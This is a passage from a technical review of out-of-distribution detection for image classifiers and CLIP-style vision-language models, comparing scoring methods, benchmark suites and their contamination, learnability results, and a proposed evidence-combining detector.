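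In a second experiment, Li and colleagues used both ID and OOD images to find a small set of feature directions in which the Mahalanobis score worked best. Restricting the score to these directions raised its AUROC by more than ten points on average, but directions chosen for one OOD collection made detection worse on others. The features therefore contained much of the information needed for detection, but it was hard to know which part to use before seeing any OOD data. Relative Mahalanobis distance and ViM both try to reduce the influence of irrelevant directions, but they use only ID data, and on transformers they improved little or not at all on the ordinary Mahalanobis score.

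Adding scores did not reliably help either. The sum of MSP and the Mahalanobis score, after putting both on the same scale, beat each alone for some networks on texture images, but had no clear advantage on iNaturalist or on the harder OOD photographs. ViM was also inconsistent. Combining two scores helps only where they fail on different images. When an OOD image has the same features as an ID image, its logits are also the same, so scores based on either will fail on it.

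The most direct remedy is to train the classifier with an extra class for everything else. Li and colleagues tried this with a network that had to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but often failed to reject hamsters and mice, which are closer to the known classes. An extra class is therefore reasonable when you can collect representative examples of what the detector must reject, such as the few kinds of faulty image a particular scanner produces. It protects much less well when the OOD inputs are different each time, as they are for a self-driving car.

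## Choosing benchmark data that test the right thing

A benchmark for OOD detection consists of an ID dataset, one or more collections of OOD images, and rules for training and tuning. Most of the OOD collections began as datasets for other tasks, and researchers later counted them as OOD because their labels matched none of the classifier's classes. Zhang and colleagues compared the test data in more than 100 papers and found no consistent pattern, so two published results for the same score may come from quite different tests.

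### The usual image benchmarks

Many small-scale tests use CIFAR-10 as the ID data and CIFAR-100 as the OOD data, or the reverse. Both come from the same collection of small web photographs, so they differ in classes but hardly at all in style. The far-OOD data are usually images of house numbers, textures and scenes.

For ImageNet, the traditional suite has four OOD sources: iNaturalist, Places, Textures and SUN, another collection of scenes. All four count as far-OOD.

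OpenOOD, first released in 2022, put many detectors and datasets into one software package. Its first version mostly used small datasets and reported a single training run per method. The outlier images it supplied for training also shared classes with the OOD test images, which turned detection into ordinary supervised classification. Version 1.5 removed that overlap, added larger tests and supplied separate OOD images for tuning:

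| ID data | Near-OOD | Far-OOD | OOD images for tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | 20 other Tiny ImageNet classes |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | 20 other Tiny ImageNet classes |
| ImageNet-200, ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | held-out part of OpenImage-O |

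MNIST contains handwritten digits. ImageNet-1K is the full thousand-class dataset, and SSB-hard has 49,000 images from 980 classes of a larger version of ImageNet. For the CIFAR tests, Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 images from Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 from Places365 because they showed classes the classifier was trained on.

They also left out the resized versions of LSUN and Tiny ImageNet, because resizing left visible artefacts that make detection trivial. The 2020 energy results and the strongest results for Generalized ODIN include these datasets, so part of the success of both methods may come from detecting the artefacts.

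### Results on OpenOOD v1.5

The table shows the AUROC, in percent, that Zhang and colleagues reported in 2023 for near-OOD and far-OOD data. They used a ResNet-18 for the first two datasets and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet-1K.

| Score | CIFAR-10, near / far | ImageNet-200, near / far | ImageNet-1K, near / far |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.03 / 90.73 | 83.34 / 90.13 | 76.02 / 85.23 |
| Energy | 87.58 / 91.21 | 82.50 / 90.86 | 75.89 / 89.47 |
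| ODIN | 82.87 / 87.96 | 80.27 / 91.71 | 74.75 / 89.47 |
| Mahalanobis | 84.20 / 89.72 | 61.93 / 74.72 | 55.44 / 74.25 |
| kNN | 90.64 / 92.96 | 81.57 / 93.16 | 71.10 / 90.18 |
| ASH | 75.27 / 78.49 | 82.38 / 93.90 | 78.17 / 95.74 |

On near-OOD data, kNN beat ASH by 15 points on CIFAR-10, but ASH beat kNN by seven on ImageNet-1K. The change from a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 to a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-1K cannot fully explain the reversal, because ASH was also slightly ahead on ImageNet-200, which used a ResNet-18. ODIN, whose original settings were tuned on OOD images, did worse than plain MSP on CIFAR-10.

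Methods that change the training did best on CIFAR-10. LogitNorm, which trains and tests with logit vectors scaled to a fixed length, reached a far-OOD AUROC of 96.74% on CIFAR-10 but 91.54% on ImageNet-1K, four points below ASH on a network trained in the standard way. Outlier Exposure had the highest near-OOD AUROC on CIFAR-100, 88.30%, but its training outliers were ImageNet photographs, much like the Tiny ImageNet photographs in the near-OOD test. Its far-OOD AUROC was 81.41%, below the 82.40% of kNN, which uses no outliers.

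Zhang and colleagues also conclude that near-OOD detection remains harder than far-OOD detection. This is partly true by construction for ImageNet, because its OOD datasets were grouped into near and far by difficulty. Those for the CIFAR datasets were grouped by content, and the pattern does not always hold for them. For example, with CIFAR-100 as the ID data, MSP had an AUROC of 80.27% on near-OOD data and 77.76% on far-OOD data.

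De la Jara and colleagues tested CLIP on the same suites in 2026, without training it on the ID data. They averaged AUROC over each suite's OOD collections. CSP is a score that also compares the image with words from WordNet, a large dictionary database.

| Score on CLIP | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxLogit | 96.2 | 85.7 | 89.3 | 77.3 |
| MCM | 94.8 | 76.6 | 91.7 | 81.9 |
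| Mahalanobis | 95.9 | 90.9 | 82.0 | 62.1 |
| CSP | 94.2 | 74.7 | 93.9 | 87.4 |

There is still no overall winner. CSP is the best of the four scores on both ImageNet datasets but the worst on both CIFAR datasets. The newer model, CLIP, also doesn't always beat older ones. With the five ImageNet-1K collections weighted equally, the 2023 figures for ASH on a ResNet-50 average 88.7%, slightly more than CSP on CLIP, although that ResNet-50 had the advantage of training on ImageNet's labels. On CIFAR-10, all four scores on CLIP beat the 92.2% that kNN averaged on a ResNet-18.

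### OOD collections that contain ID objects

A dataset can share no labels with ImageNet and still show ImageNet objects. The Places dataset labels its photographs by scene, but a scene usually contains objects. Textures has a category called "honeycombed", and honeycomb is one of ImageNet's thousand classes.

*In or Out?* reports an inspection of the test images that found in-distribution objects in 59.5% of those from Places, 25.6% from Textures and 2.5% from iNaturalist. When a detector accepts such an image because it recognises the object, the benchmark records an error.

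The effect on the results can be large. Suppose the 59.5% of Places images that contain ID objects score like any other ID images. At the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, a detector would also accept 95% of these. Even if it rejected every genuine OOD image, its measured FPR95 would be 0.595 × 95%, or 56.5%. In practice, some of the images with ID objects will score lower, because the object may be small or partly hidden.

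Contamination can also reverse a comparison. In this invented example, the last column weights the other two by 59.5% and 40.5%:

| Detector | ID-object images accepted | Genuine OOD images accepted | Measured FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 20% | 64.6% |
| B | 60% | 40% | 51.9% |

Detector B has the better published figure, although it accepts twice as many genuine OOD images as A. Its advantage comes entirely from rejecting images that show known classes.

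The same researchers built NINCO to avoid this problem. It has 5,879 images in 64 classes, and they checked each image for ID objects by eye. They also supply artificial images as "unit tests", simple cases that any usable detector should reject. Results for individual classes can reveal failures that are not visible in an average. ImageNet-OOD is a larger, hand-curated set of 31,807 images from 637 classes. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes it as a test of semantic shift.

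De la Jara and colleagues found a more basic fault in the traditional suite. A photograph filed under "igloo" in Places is also in the ImageNet validation set. The two files have the same dimensions and alignment, and 72.9% of their colour values are identical. The rest differ only because of compression, so any detector that separates the two files is responding to the compression.

They also measured how similar the four traditional OOD sources are to ImageNet as a whole. The probe had three steps:

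1. For each ImageNet class, they put 25 validation images in a gallery and kept 25 others as ID queries.
2. They used CLIP to turn all the images into vectors, and scored each query by its highest cosine similarity to any of the 25,000 gallery images.
3. They set the threshold to accept 95% of the ID queries, then scored 5,000 images from each OOD source in the same way.

Between 93.7% and 99.3% of the nominally OOD images passed, depending on the source. A score unrelated to whether an image was OOD would pass 95%, so this similarity was useless for detection at that threshold.

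The probe shows that "far-OOD" in this suite describes the labels and not the overall look of the images. It does not show that 93.7% or more of the images are duplicates or contain ID objects. Nearly all of the iNaturalist images passed, but *In or Out?* found ID objects in only 2.5% of them. The probe also does not rule out a detector that can separate the datasets. On the same four sources, De la Jara and colleagues obtained an average FPR95 of 42.7% with MCM and 26.0% with NegLabel, another score that uses WordNet.

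De la Jara and colleagues chose OpenOOD v1.5 for their main tests to avoid these known faults. It drops SUN and Places from the ImageNet tests, but it keeps Textures and uses SSB-hard as near-OOD data. *In or Out?* reported that 41.6% of SSB-hard images contain ID objects. For near-OOD performance on ImageNet, the separate NINCO result is therefore more trustworthy than the published average of SSB-hard and NINCO.

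### Separating new classes from new appearances

An OOD collection is contaminated if it also contains ID objects, but even a clean one can mix two kinds of shift. Places images differ from an ImageNet classifier's training data in both their classes and their style of photograph, so a high AUROC doesn't show which difference the detector responded to.

Wang and colleagues show why it matters whether an image contains a new class or a known class in new conditions. Their example is a driving system that has learned to recognise cars by day. The system might need to refuse to classify a bicycle, which is a new class, but a warning about lower accuracy may be enough for a car at night.

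In the first of their study's two stages, Wang and colleagues combined several scores with three ways of training a ResNet-18. They tested each combination on OOD detection, using six outside datasets, and on open-set recognition, using held-out classes. With ordinary training on CIFAR-10, the average AUROC on the outside datasets was 93.41% for MSP, 94.38% for MaxLogit and 94.53% for energy. On the held-out classes, it was 88.90%, 90.32% and 90.34%, respectively. The two leading scores, MaxLogit and energy, are the ones they class as sensitive to the magnitude (length) of the feature vector.

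The advantage depended on the training recipe. After training with MixUp, the averages on the outside collections fell to 87.82% for MSP, 86.57% for MaxLogit and 83.48% for energy, which moved energy from the best of the three to the worst. On held-out classes, energy and MaxLogit still led MSP by about 1.5 points.

The second stage used a ResNet-50 and tested semantic and covariate shift separately. The semantic tests used unseen ImageNet classes and unseen bird species. The covariate tests used known classes in changed form. ImageNet-C applies corruptions such as noise and blur, ImageNet-R contains renditions such as drawings and sculptures, and Waterbirds changes the background behind a bird. The table gives AUROC in percent, averaged over five runs.

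| Score | ImageNet-R alone | All covariate tests | All semantic tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 80.53 | 75.54 | 80.68 |
| MaxLogit | 86.71 | 77.92 | 80.74 |
| Energy | 87.04 | 78.05 | 80.65 |

At this scale, magnitude-sensitive scores were better at detecting changed appearances but no better at detecting new classes. Wang and colleagues conclude that such scores still show promise on large datasets. That is true for users who want a warning whenever images look unusual, but for other users, the higher figure for ImageNet-R means more false alarms.

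Full-spectrum tests measure these false alarms. They keep the same OOD collections but expand the ID set with images of known classes whose appearance has changed, which a detector should accept. OpenOOD v1.5 adds 10,000 corrupted images from ImageNet-C, all of ImageNet-R, and ImageNet-V2, a newly collected set of ordinary photographs of the original classes.

On ImageNet-1K, adding images of known classes with a changed appearance to the ID side lowered most detectors' near-OOD AUROC by more than ten points. MSP fell from 76.02% to 60.79%. The added images, which include 30,000 from ImageNet-R and 10,000 from ImageNet-V2, make up 50,000 of the 95,000 ID images. Because AUROC is an average over ID images, the drop implies an AUROC of about 47% for the added images alone. MSP therefore scored new classes as slightly more in-distribution than known classes with a changed appearance.

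MOS, a method that trains the classifier on groups of related classes, had the smallest drop, from 72.85% to 66.17%, but it also started lower.

The full-spectrum test reflects Zhang and colleagues' view that a blurry dog is still a dog. However, the ordinary ResNet-50 classifies only 54.35% of the enlarged ID set correctly, compared with 76.18% of the original, so the test rewards a detector for accepting images that the classifier often mislabels. The test suits a system whose classifier can handle changes in appearance. Otherwise, rejecting those images may be safer, and designers of medical benchmarks often face this choice.

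### What a benchmark result can establish

Even a clean benchmark with the right kind of shift tests only particular OOD data. A detector with a fixed threshold accepts some inputs and rejects the rest. Unless every input it accepts is ID, there is some OOD distribution that it accepts entirely.

The earlier example with 20 ID images shows how easily this can happen. Two of its five OOD images passed the threshold. If the OOD data consisted only of images with those two scores, in equal numbers, FPR95 would rise from 40% to 100% and AUROC would fall from 84% to 65%, even though the detector and the ID data stayed the same.

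This argument concerns a detector that is already fixed. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), which extends a 2022 conference paper, establishes when a learning algorithm with enough ID data can find a detector that works for every OOD distribution.

They call OOD detection learnable if some algorithm, given only ID training data, gets as close as desired to the best detector available to it as the data grow. One rate of improvement has to hold for every pair of ID and OOD distributions under consideration. The answer depends on which pairs those are. For error rates, their main results are:

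| Pairs of distributions considered | Is OOD detection learnable? |
|---|---|
| Every possible pair | No, unless all the available detectors make the same accept-or-reject decisions |
| Every pair without overlap | For fully connected networks, only if the number of possible inputs is finite |
| Pairs with finitely many ID distributions, and bounded inputs | Exactly when a compatibility condition holds |

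Overlap between ID and OOD images is a problem because no amount of ID training data can show how common OOD inputs will be. Suppose 10% of ID images look exactly like 10% of OOD images. A detector can accept all of these images, including the OOD ones, or reject them all, including the ID ones. The better choice depends on the proportion of OOD inputs.

The compatibility condition rules out such conflicts. It requires that, for each ID distribution and any small tolerance, a single detector come within that tolerance of the lowest possible error on the ID data and on every OOD distribution that might accompany them. If the condition holds, the excess error can shrink at almost the rate of 1/√n, where n is the number of training images.

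The finite case has limited practical use. Digital images are finite in number, but a CIFAR image has 3,072 colour values with 256 levels each, so there are 256 to the power of 3,072 possible inputs. An algorithm could accept only the images it saw in training. If ID and OOD images don't overlap, this rule becomes correct once the training data include every possible ID image, which will never happen.

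Fang and colleagues also prove corresponding results for AUROC. They conclude that "we should not expect a universally working OOD detection algorithm", but their theory allows success in restricted settings, such as when ID and OOD images clearly differ in content and style. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) reaches a less pessimistic conclusion by weakening the guarantee. Its non-uniform guarantee lets the required sample size vary from case to case, whereas a uniform one requires a single size to be enough in all cases. Several of the impossible cases then become learnable. This does not help users who cannot tell which case applies, because they do not know how much data would be enough.

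A benchmark result shows only how well a score separated a particular set of OOD images from the ID data used, on the network tested. Extending that result to another deployment assumes that its inputs resemble the tested ones in the respects that the score measures. Good results on many varied OOD collections make this assumption more plausible for new OOD data, but they provide little evidence about new ID data. De la Jara and colleagues audited CLIP on seventeen ID datasets, and every detector they tried had an FPR95 above 80% on at least one of them.

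### Reading a published benchmark table

Six details determine how much a table of results can tell someone who wants to install a detector.

- ID data: Check the number of classes and how similar they are, as well as the type of image. Check also whether known classes with a changed appearance count as ID, as OOD, or do not occur in the test.
- OOD data: Look for results on each collection, since an average can hide a failure on the one most like the expected inputs. Find out whether anyone removed ID objects image by image or only compared lists of labels.
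- Network: Note the architecture, the training recipe and any pretraining, which may have covered the OOD classes. ASH and ReAct were the two best scores on v1.5's ResNet-50, but both did much worse on its transformers.
- Tuning data: Find out which OOD images the developers used to choose settings. OpenOOD v1.5 keeps tuning and test images apart, but on ImageNet its tuning images come from OpenImage-O, which is also one of the test collections.
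- Metric: For FPR95, check which group counts as positive. Averaging v1.5's CIFAR-10 results over its six collections gives an AUROC of 89.83% for MSP and 90.00% for energy, exactly the figures that Wu and colleagues report. Their baselines therefore almost certainly come from OpenOOD and follow its convention, so their FPR95 figures are not comparable with the 2020 energy results. The method of averaging matters too. According to a note in pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.dataset.img.ninco*, part of a software library for such tests, pooling all the NINCO images gives slightly different results from the original method, which averages over classes.
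- Spread across runs: Compare the gap between two scores with the variation between training runs. On far-OOD data for CIFAR-10, v1.5 gives 90.73% for MSP with a standard deviation of 0.43 over three runs, and 91.21% for energy with a standard deviation of 0.92, so the half-point gap is weak evidence for either score. Its ImageNet-1K results come from a single trained network and have no standard deviation at all.

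## Moving a score to a new set of images with a vision-language model

An ordinary classifier has to be retrained for every new set of classes, but a vision-language model (VLM) such as CLIP needs only a new list of class names. The formula for the score stays the same, but the score that did best on ImageNet may not do best on other data. De la Jara and colleagues tested reusing ImageNet's best score on seventeen ID datasets and found that the ranking of the scores often reversed.

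### Classifying from class names alone

CLIP consists of two networks, one for images and one for text, that output vectors of the same length. Its developers trained them together on 400 million image-text pairs so that the vector for an image points in a similar direction to the vector for its description.

To build a bird classifier, a developer puts each species name into a template such as "a photo of a ..." and stores the resulting text vectors. The classifier assigns a new image to the species whose text vector has the highest cosine similarity with the image vector. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because it uses no training images of the ID classes.

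Whether an image is ID therefore depends on the list of class names, not on CLIP's training data. CLIP has almost certainly trained on images of cars, but a photograph of a car is still OOD for a classifier whose only classes are birds.

### MCM, GL-MCM and NegLabel

Ming, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations*, proposed maximum concept matching (MCM), which applies the softmax to the cosines s_i:

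MCM(x) = max_i exp(s_i/T) / [exp(s_1/T) + ... + exp(s_K/T)]

They set T to 1, which is so high for cosines that MCM ranks images by sharpness, as explained earlier. They justify the softmax by arguing that an OOD image tends to have similar cosines with all the class names, while an ID image has one that stands out. They prove that if all the cosines except the highest are nearly equal for every OOD image, MCM with a high enough temperature accepts no more OOD images than MaxLogit, which uses only the largest cosine.

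Their results already showed that MCM's advantage over MaxLogit depends on the ID data. On ImageNet-1K, the average FPR95 was 42.7% for MCM and 69.1% for MaxLogit, but on Oxford Pets, a collection of cat and dog breeds, it was 1.7% for MCM and 0.1% for MaxLogit.

MCM uses a single vector for the whole image, which can be a problem when the picture shows several things. Most ImageNet photographs of stretchers, for example, also show people. Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *GL-MCM*, therefore also compute a vector for each patch of the image, on a 14 × 14 grid. They apply the same softmax to each patch, take the highest value over all patches and classes, and add it to the original score:

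GL-MCM(x) = MCM(x) + λ × (highest patch value)

A larger λ makes the detector more likely to accept an image where a known object fills only a small part. With λ = 0.5, average FPR95 on ImageNet-1K fell from 42.7% to 35.3%. The patch value alone had an FPR95 of 73.6%, so it is useful only when added to the whole-image value. On MS-COCO photographs, where every ID image also contained an OOD object, GL-MCM with λ = 1 lowered FPR95 from 74.0% to 62.2%.

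NegLabel compares the image with words that name none of the classes as well as with the class names. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models*, describe the following steps:

1. Take the nouns and adjectives in WordNet and compute a text vector for each.
2. Measure how far each word is from the ID class names. The distance is the 5th percentile over all the names, so that one unusual class name does not decide the result.
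3. Keep the 10,000 words that are furthest away. These are the negative labels.
4. For each image, add up exp(s/0.01) over the class names to get A, and over the negative labels to get B. The score is A/(A + B).

Suppose an ID image has a cosine of 0.30 with its class name and 0.25 with the closest negative label, and the other words contribute almost nothing. The ratio of A to B is exp(5), or 148, so the score is 99.3%. An OOD image with cosines of 0.24 and 0.28 scores 1.8%. NegLabel divides the negative labels into 100 groups and averages the groups' scores, which reduces the effect of a chance match with one word. On the traditional ImageNet-1K suite, its average FPR95 was 25.4%, compared with 43.9% for MCM.

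### Seventeen ID datasets with the same detectors

De la Jara and colleagues ran seven detectors on CLIP with fixed code, image preprocessing and evaluation rules. They computed MSP from the softmax with CLIP's usual scaling factor of about 100, and energy from the unscaled cosines at T = 1. The Mahalanobis score needs ID images to estimate its class means, but it uses CLIP's predictions instead of the images' labels.

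For the CIFAR datasets and MNIST, the OOD images came from each dataset's own collection in OpenOOD v1.5. For all the other ID datasets, they were the images that OpenOOD v1.5 uses for ImageNet. The table gives FPR95 in percent for nine of the seventeen ID datasets. CUB-200 contains images of 200 bird species, Caltech-101 contains photographs of objects, and EuroSAT contains satellite tiles. Quickdraw contains line drawings and Painting contains paintings, both from DomainNet.

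| ID data | MSP | MCM | GL-MCM | MaxLogit | Energy | Mahalanobis | NegLabel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K | 68 | 61 | 51 | 75 | 97 | 96 | 47 |
| CUB-200 | 77 | 23 | 47 | 2 | 21 | 2 | 2 |
| Caltech-101 | 34 | 27 | 22 | 34 | 95 | 27 | 24 |
| EuroSAT | 98 | 98 | 88 | 61 | 22 | 0 | 38 |
| Quickdraw | 97 | 97 | 96 | 40 | 16 | 0 | 45 |
| Painting | 89 | 90 | 83 | 99 | 99 | 90 | 50 |
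| CIFAR-10 | 24 | 18 | 18 | 15 | 70 | 17 | 36 |
| CIFAR-100 | 87 | 83 | 68 | 65 | 78 | 39 | 89 |
| MNIST | 35 | 32 | 32 | 24 | 33 | 0 | 70 |
| Mean of 16 datasets | 63.7 | 55.8 | 52.4 | 51.3 | 68.1 | 34.9 | 36.5 |
| Worst of 16 datasets | 98 | 98 | 96 | 100 | 100 | 96 | 89 |

(The mean and worst rows leave out a dataset of textures, because the shared OOD images include textures from the same source.)

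Every detector has an FPR95 above 80% on at least one dataset. Energy is the worst of the seven on ImageNet-1K but much better than MCM on satellite tiles and line drawings. Mahalanobis has the lowest mean FPR95 but accepts 96% of the OOD images on ImageNet-1K. A shortage of ID images may contribute to that failure, since a later test of Mahalanobis on the same dataset used only 1,000 images for 1,000 classes. The shortage is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Ming and colleagues also found Mahalanobis much weaker than MCM on CLIP's ImageNet features, with an AUROC of 73.1% against 90.8%.

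Some of the high figures are inflated because De la Jara and colleagues did not remove images of ID classes from the shared OOD collections. DomainNet's classes are mostly everyday objects, so an "OOD" photograph may show the same kind of object as an ID painting. A detector that accepts such a photograph as ID has recognised a known class, but this is counted as an error. On ImageNet, CIFAR and MNIST alone, which have their standard OOD collections, MaxLogit's worst result is 75% and GL-MCM's is 68%. Each of the other five detectors still exceeds 80% on at least one of these datasets, and the best detector still changes from NegLabel on ImageNet-1K to MaxLogit on CIFAR-10 and Mahalanobis on MNIST.

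The wording of the text template may also have affected the results. All the detectors except NegLabel used "a photo of a ...", even when the images were satellite tiles or drawings. Lee, Cao and colleagues (2025) found in *An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection* that such detectors withstand common image noise but are highly sensitive to the phrasing of the text. In tests on a larger CLIP model, Ming and colleagues lowered MCM's FPR95 on ImageNet-1K from 38.2% to 35.2% by averaging the text vectors from five templates. A template written for satellite images might therefore improve some of the worst figures.

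### Changing the vision-language model

De la Jara and colleagues repeated the comparison with two newer VLMs, SigLIP 2 and PE-Core, using all the available images and the five detectors that need neither WordNet nor fitting to ID images. They counted the DomainNet styles as one unit, which gave 13 units in total. The best detector changed with the VLM in seven of them. Few of these changes look like chance, because the leading detector ranked first in more than 95% of resamples in 33 of the 39 combinations of unit and VLM.

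On CIFAR-10, MaxLogit was the best score with CLIP and SigLIP 2, while MCM was best with PE-Core. On MNIST's handwritten digits, replacing CLIP with SigLIP 2 raised MCM's FPR95 from 31.5% to 88.9% but lowered MaxLogit's from 23.4% to 10.0%. Upgrading the VLM and keeping MCM would therefore have made the detector far worse on these images, while upgrading and using MaxLogit would have improved it.

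### Level, sharpness and the number of classes

De la Jara and colleagues attribute most of the reversals to the fact that MCM measures sharpness, whereas MaxLogit and energy measure level.

The following invented cosines show why the better score depends on the ID classes:

| ID classes | Image | Largest cosine | Average cosine | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 bird species | Bird (ID) | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.05 |
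| 200 bird species | Car (OOD) | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 varied objects | Terrier (ID) | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 1,000 varied objects | Unlisted plant (OOD) | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.09 |

On CUB-200, a photograph of a bird matches the names of many similar species, so its best match does not stand out much from the average. But it matches all of these names more strongly than a photograph of a car does, so the largest cosine separates the two images. MaxLogit, which uses the largest cosine directly, had an FPR95 of 2% there, compared with 23% for MCM, which depends on how much the best match stands out. On ImageNet, most class names have nothing to do with a given ID image, so the correct one stands out. An OOD image may have an equally high largest cosine, but it tends not to match any one name distinctly. MCM therefore did better on ImageNet, with an FPR95 of 61% compared with 75% for MaxLogit.

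Satellite tiles and line drawings are unlike most of the photographs CLIP was trained on, and none of the ID class names is a clear match for them. On EuroSAT, MCM's FPR95 was 98%, slightly worse than the 95% or so expected from an uninformative score. In the larger test with all the images, MCM's AUROC on EuroSAT was 20.2%, so it usually ranked OOD photographs as more in-distribution than the satellite tiles. Energy's AUROC on the same images was 95.9%.

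The length of the class list also matters. When De la Jara and colleagues drew random subsets of ImageNet classes and kept the OOD images fixed, MaxLogit fell further behind MCM as the number of classes grew. With a longer list, an OOD image is more likely to closely match some class name, so a high MaxLogit score is weaker evidence that an image is in-distribution.

Long class lists also made detection harder in an independent test. *COOkeD* (Humblot-Renaux, Franchi and colleagues, 2025) used the same near-OOD images for ImageNet-200 and ImageNet-1K, and MCM's AUROC was 84.6% with 200 classes and 68.9% with 1,000. Adding classes to a deployed VLM takes only a few words of text, but it can change the error rate and which score to use.

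### When extra words help and when they do not

NegLabel improved on MCM's FPR95 by 13.1 points on ImageNet, but was 6.8 points worse on CIFAR-100 and 38.4 points worse on MNIST. De la Jara and colleagues found that the negative labels hardly adapt to each new set of classes, even though the method chooses words far from the ID names. Between 89.5% and 93.0% of the words chosen for other datasets were the same as those chosen for ImageNet.

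An experiment by Jiang and colleagues suggests a reason. NegLabel's average AUROC was 53.2% with only the 100 words furthest from the ImageNet class names, and 90.3% with 100 random words. The furthest words were apparently so remote that they matched OOD images no better than they matched ID images. If such words are remote from almost any list of classes, the method will choose many of them whatever the classes are. However, the full selection of 10,000 words beat random words, with an FPR95 of 25.4% against 34.7%.

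The method works only if OOD images match the negative labels better than ID images do. Jiang and colleagues show this with a simplified score that counts how many negative labels an image matches. Let p_1 be the probability that an ID image matches a given negative label, and p_2 the same probability for an OOD image. Adding negative labels makes the counts for ID and OOD images easier to separate if p_2 is larger than p_1, but makes detection worse if p_1 is larger.

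On MNIST the gap was probably small. CLIP classifies only 38.4% of the digits correctly, so a picture of a 7 may match unrelated words about as well as the name of its own class. The negative labels still gave an AUROC of 76.4%, which is better than chance but well below MCM's 93.5%.

De la Jara and colleagues found that NegLabel had a lower FPR95 than MCM on 14 of the 17 ID datasets, including satellite tiles, paintings and line drawings. These results support a narrower conclusion than theirs, which was that WordNet covers the difference between ID and OOD images well for ImageNet and poorly elsewhere. The three exceptions, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and MNIST, were also the only datasets with different OOD images, so the reversal could come from the OOD images as much as from the ID images. Jiang and colleagues also found NegLabel better than MCM on average for seven ID datasets and for sketches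 and other renditions of ImageNet classes, but they used the same four OOD sources throughout.

The test by Humblot-Renaux and colleagues separates the two possibilities better, because its near-OOD images come from held-out classes in the ID dataset or a closely related one. The table gives AUROC with CLIP, in percent. PatternNet is a collection of satellite images.

| ID data | MCM, near / far | NegLabel, near / far |
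|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K | 68.90 / 91.33 | 73.15 / 94.65 |
| PatternNet | 71.85 / 86.81 | 65.85 / 98.49 |
| Textures | 61.84 / 86.91 | 55.03 / 90.67 |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.63 / 79.10 | 70.10 / 66.77 |

With satellite images as the ID data, NegLabel was nearly 12 points better than MCM on far-OOD images but six points worse on unseen kinds of satellite image. NegLabel's extra words help to detect ordinary photographs, but help much less when the unknown class looks like the known ones, which is often the more important case.

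Later methods try to choose negative labels more carefully. Ansari, Wang and Xiong (2025) found that NegLabel and the related CSP reject ID images when a negative label is a proper noun or a subcategory of an ID class. For example, if "dog" is a class and a breed name is a negative label, these methods may treat photographs of that breed as OOD. Their own method, *NegRefine*, filters out such labels. *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2026) corrects for the bias that unreliable negative labels introduce. Both methods still depend on which words their source contains.

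### The Complementary Evidence Guard

Since different ID datasets favour different evidence, De la Jara and colleagues propose checking several kinds at once. Their Complementary Evidence Guard is an addition to an existing detector, which they call the base. It needs about 1,000 unlabelled ID images for calibration but no OOD images, and takes three steps:

1. Compute the base score, the level and the sharpness of the input. Level and sharpness each combine a value for the whole image with one for its patches, after expressing both in standard deviations from the ID average.
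2. Convert each of the three numbers to a percentile, the share of calibration images that score no higher.
3. Take the lowest of the three percentiles as the new score.

For example, suppose a photograph of a street is scored with CLIP as the VLM, ImageNet classes and MCM as the base. The best match is "truck", with a cosine of 0.21, and the average cosine is 0.10. If the largest cosine for ID images has an average of 0.28 and a standard deviation of 0.03, the street's is 2.3 standard deviations below average. If its patches are 1.9 standard deviations below average, the two add up to a level of −4.2, and perhaps only 12 of the 1,000 calibration images have a level that low.

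The sharpness of the whole image is 0.21 − 0.10 = 0.11, which we can suppose is slightly above the ID average. The percentiles might then be:

| Evidence | Percentile among ID images |
|---|---|
| MCM (base) | 63% |
| Sharpness | 62% |
| Level | 1.2% |
| Guard score (lowest) | 1.2% |

MCM alone would accept the photograph, because a threshold that keeps 95% of ID images rejects only those below the 5th percentile. The guard's threshold has to be lower than 5%, since any of the three scores can reject an ID image. It would be 5% if the three scores always rejected the same ID images, and 1.7% if no two ever rejected the same one. The street's score is below even 1.7%, so the guard rejects it. Averaging the three percentiles would give 42% and hide the weak match.

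De la Jara and colleagues tested the guard on five ID datasets. The table gives FPR95 in percent with CLIP. The average weights ImageNet, CIFAR and MNIST equally.

| ID data | MCM | MCM with guard | NegLabel | NegLabel with guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K | 60.0 | 53.9 | 46.2 | 46.0 |
| ImageNet-200 | 32.2 | 28.9 | 29.3 | 26.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 19.4 | 11.5 | 36.1 | 11.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 82.4 | 56.8 | 88.7 | 59.4 |
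| MNIST | 30.8 | 16.0 | 69.0 | 15.8 |
| Average | 42.6 | 30.5 | 56.4 | 29.2 |

The guard lowered the average error rate for all nine base detectors, for example from 38.1% to 28.8% for GL-MCM and from 68.0% to 32.1% for energy. With the guard, the choice of base detector also mattered less, since very different detectors ended up with similar error rates.

Any additional test makes a detector stricter, so the researchers checked whether the kind of evidence mattered. They replaced level and sharpness with other quantities and recalibrated the threshold each time. With MCM as the base, the average FPR95 rose from 42.6% to 47.2% with either the entropy of the class probabilities or the variance of the logits, and to 54.1% with random noise. Adding only sharpness lowered it to 37.5%, and adding only the level lowered it to 32.0%. This fits the explanation of the reversals, because MCM leaves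 out the level.

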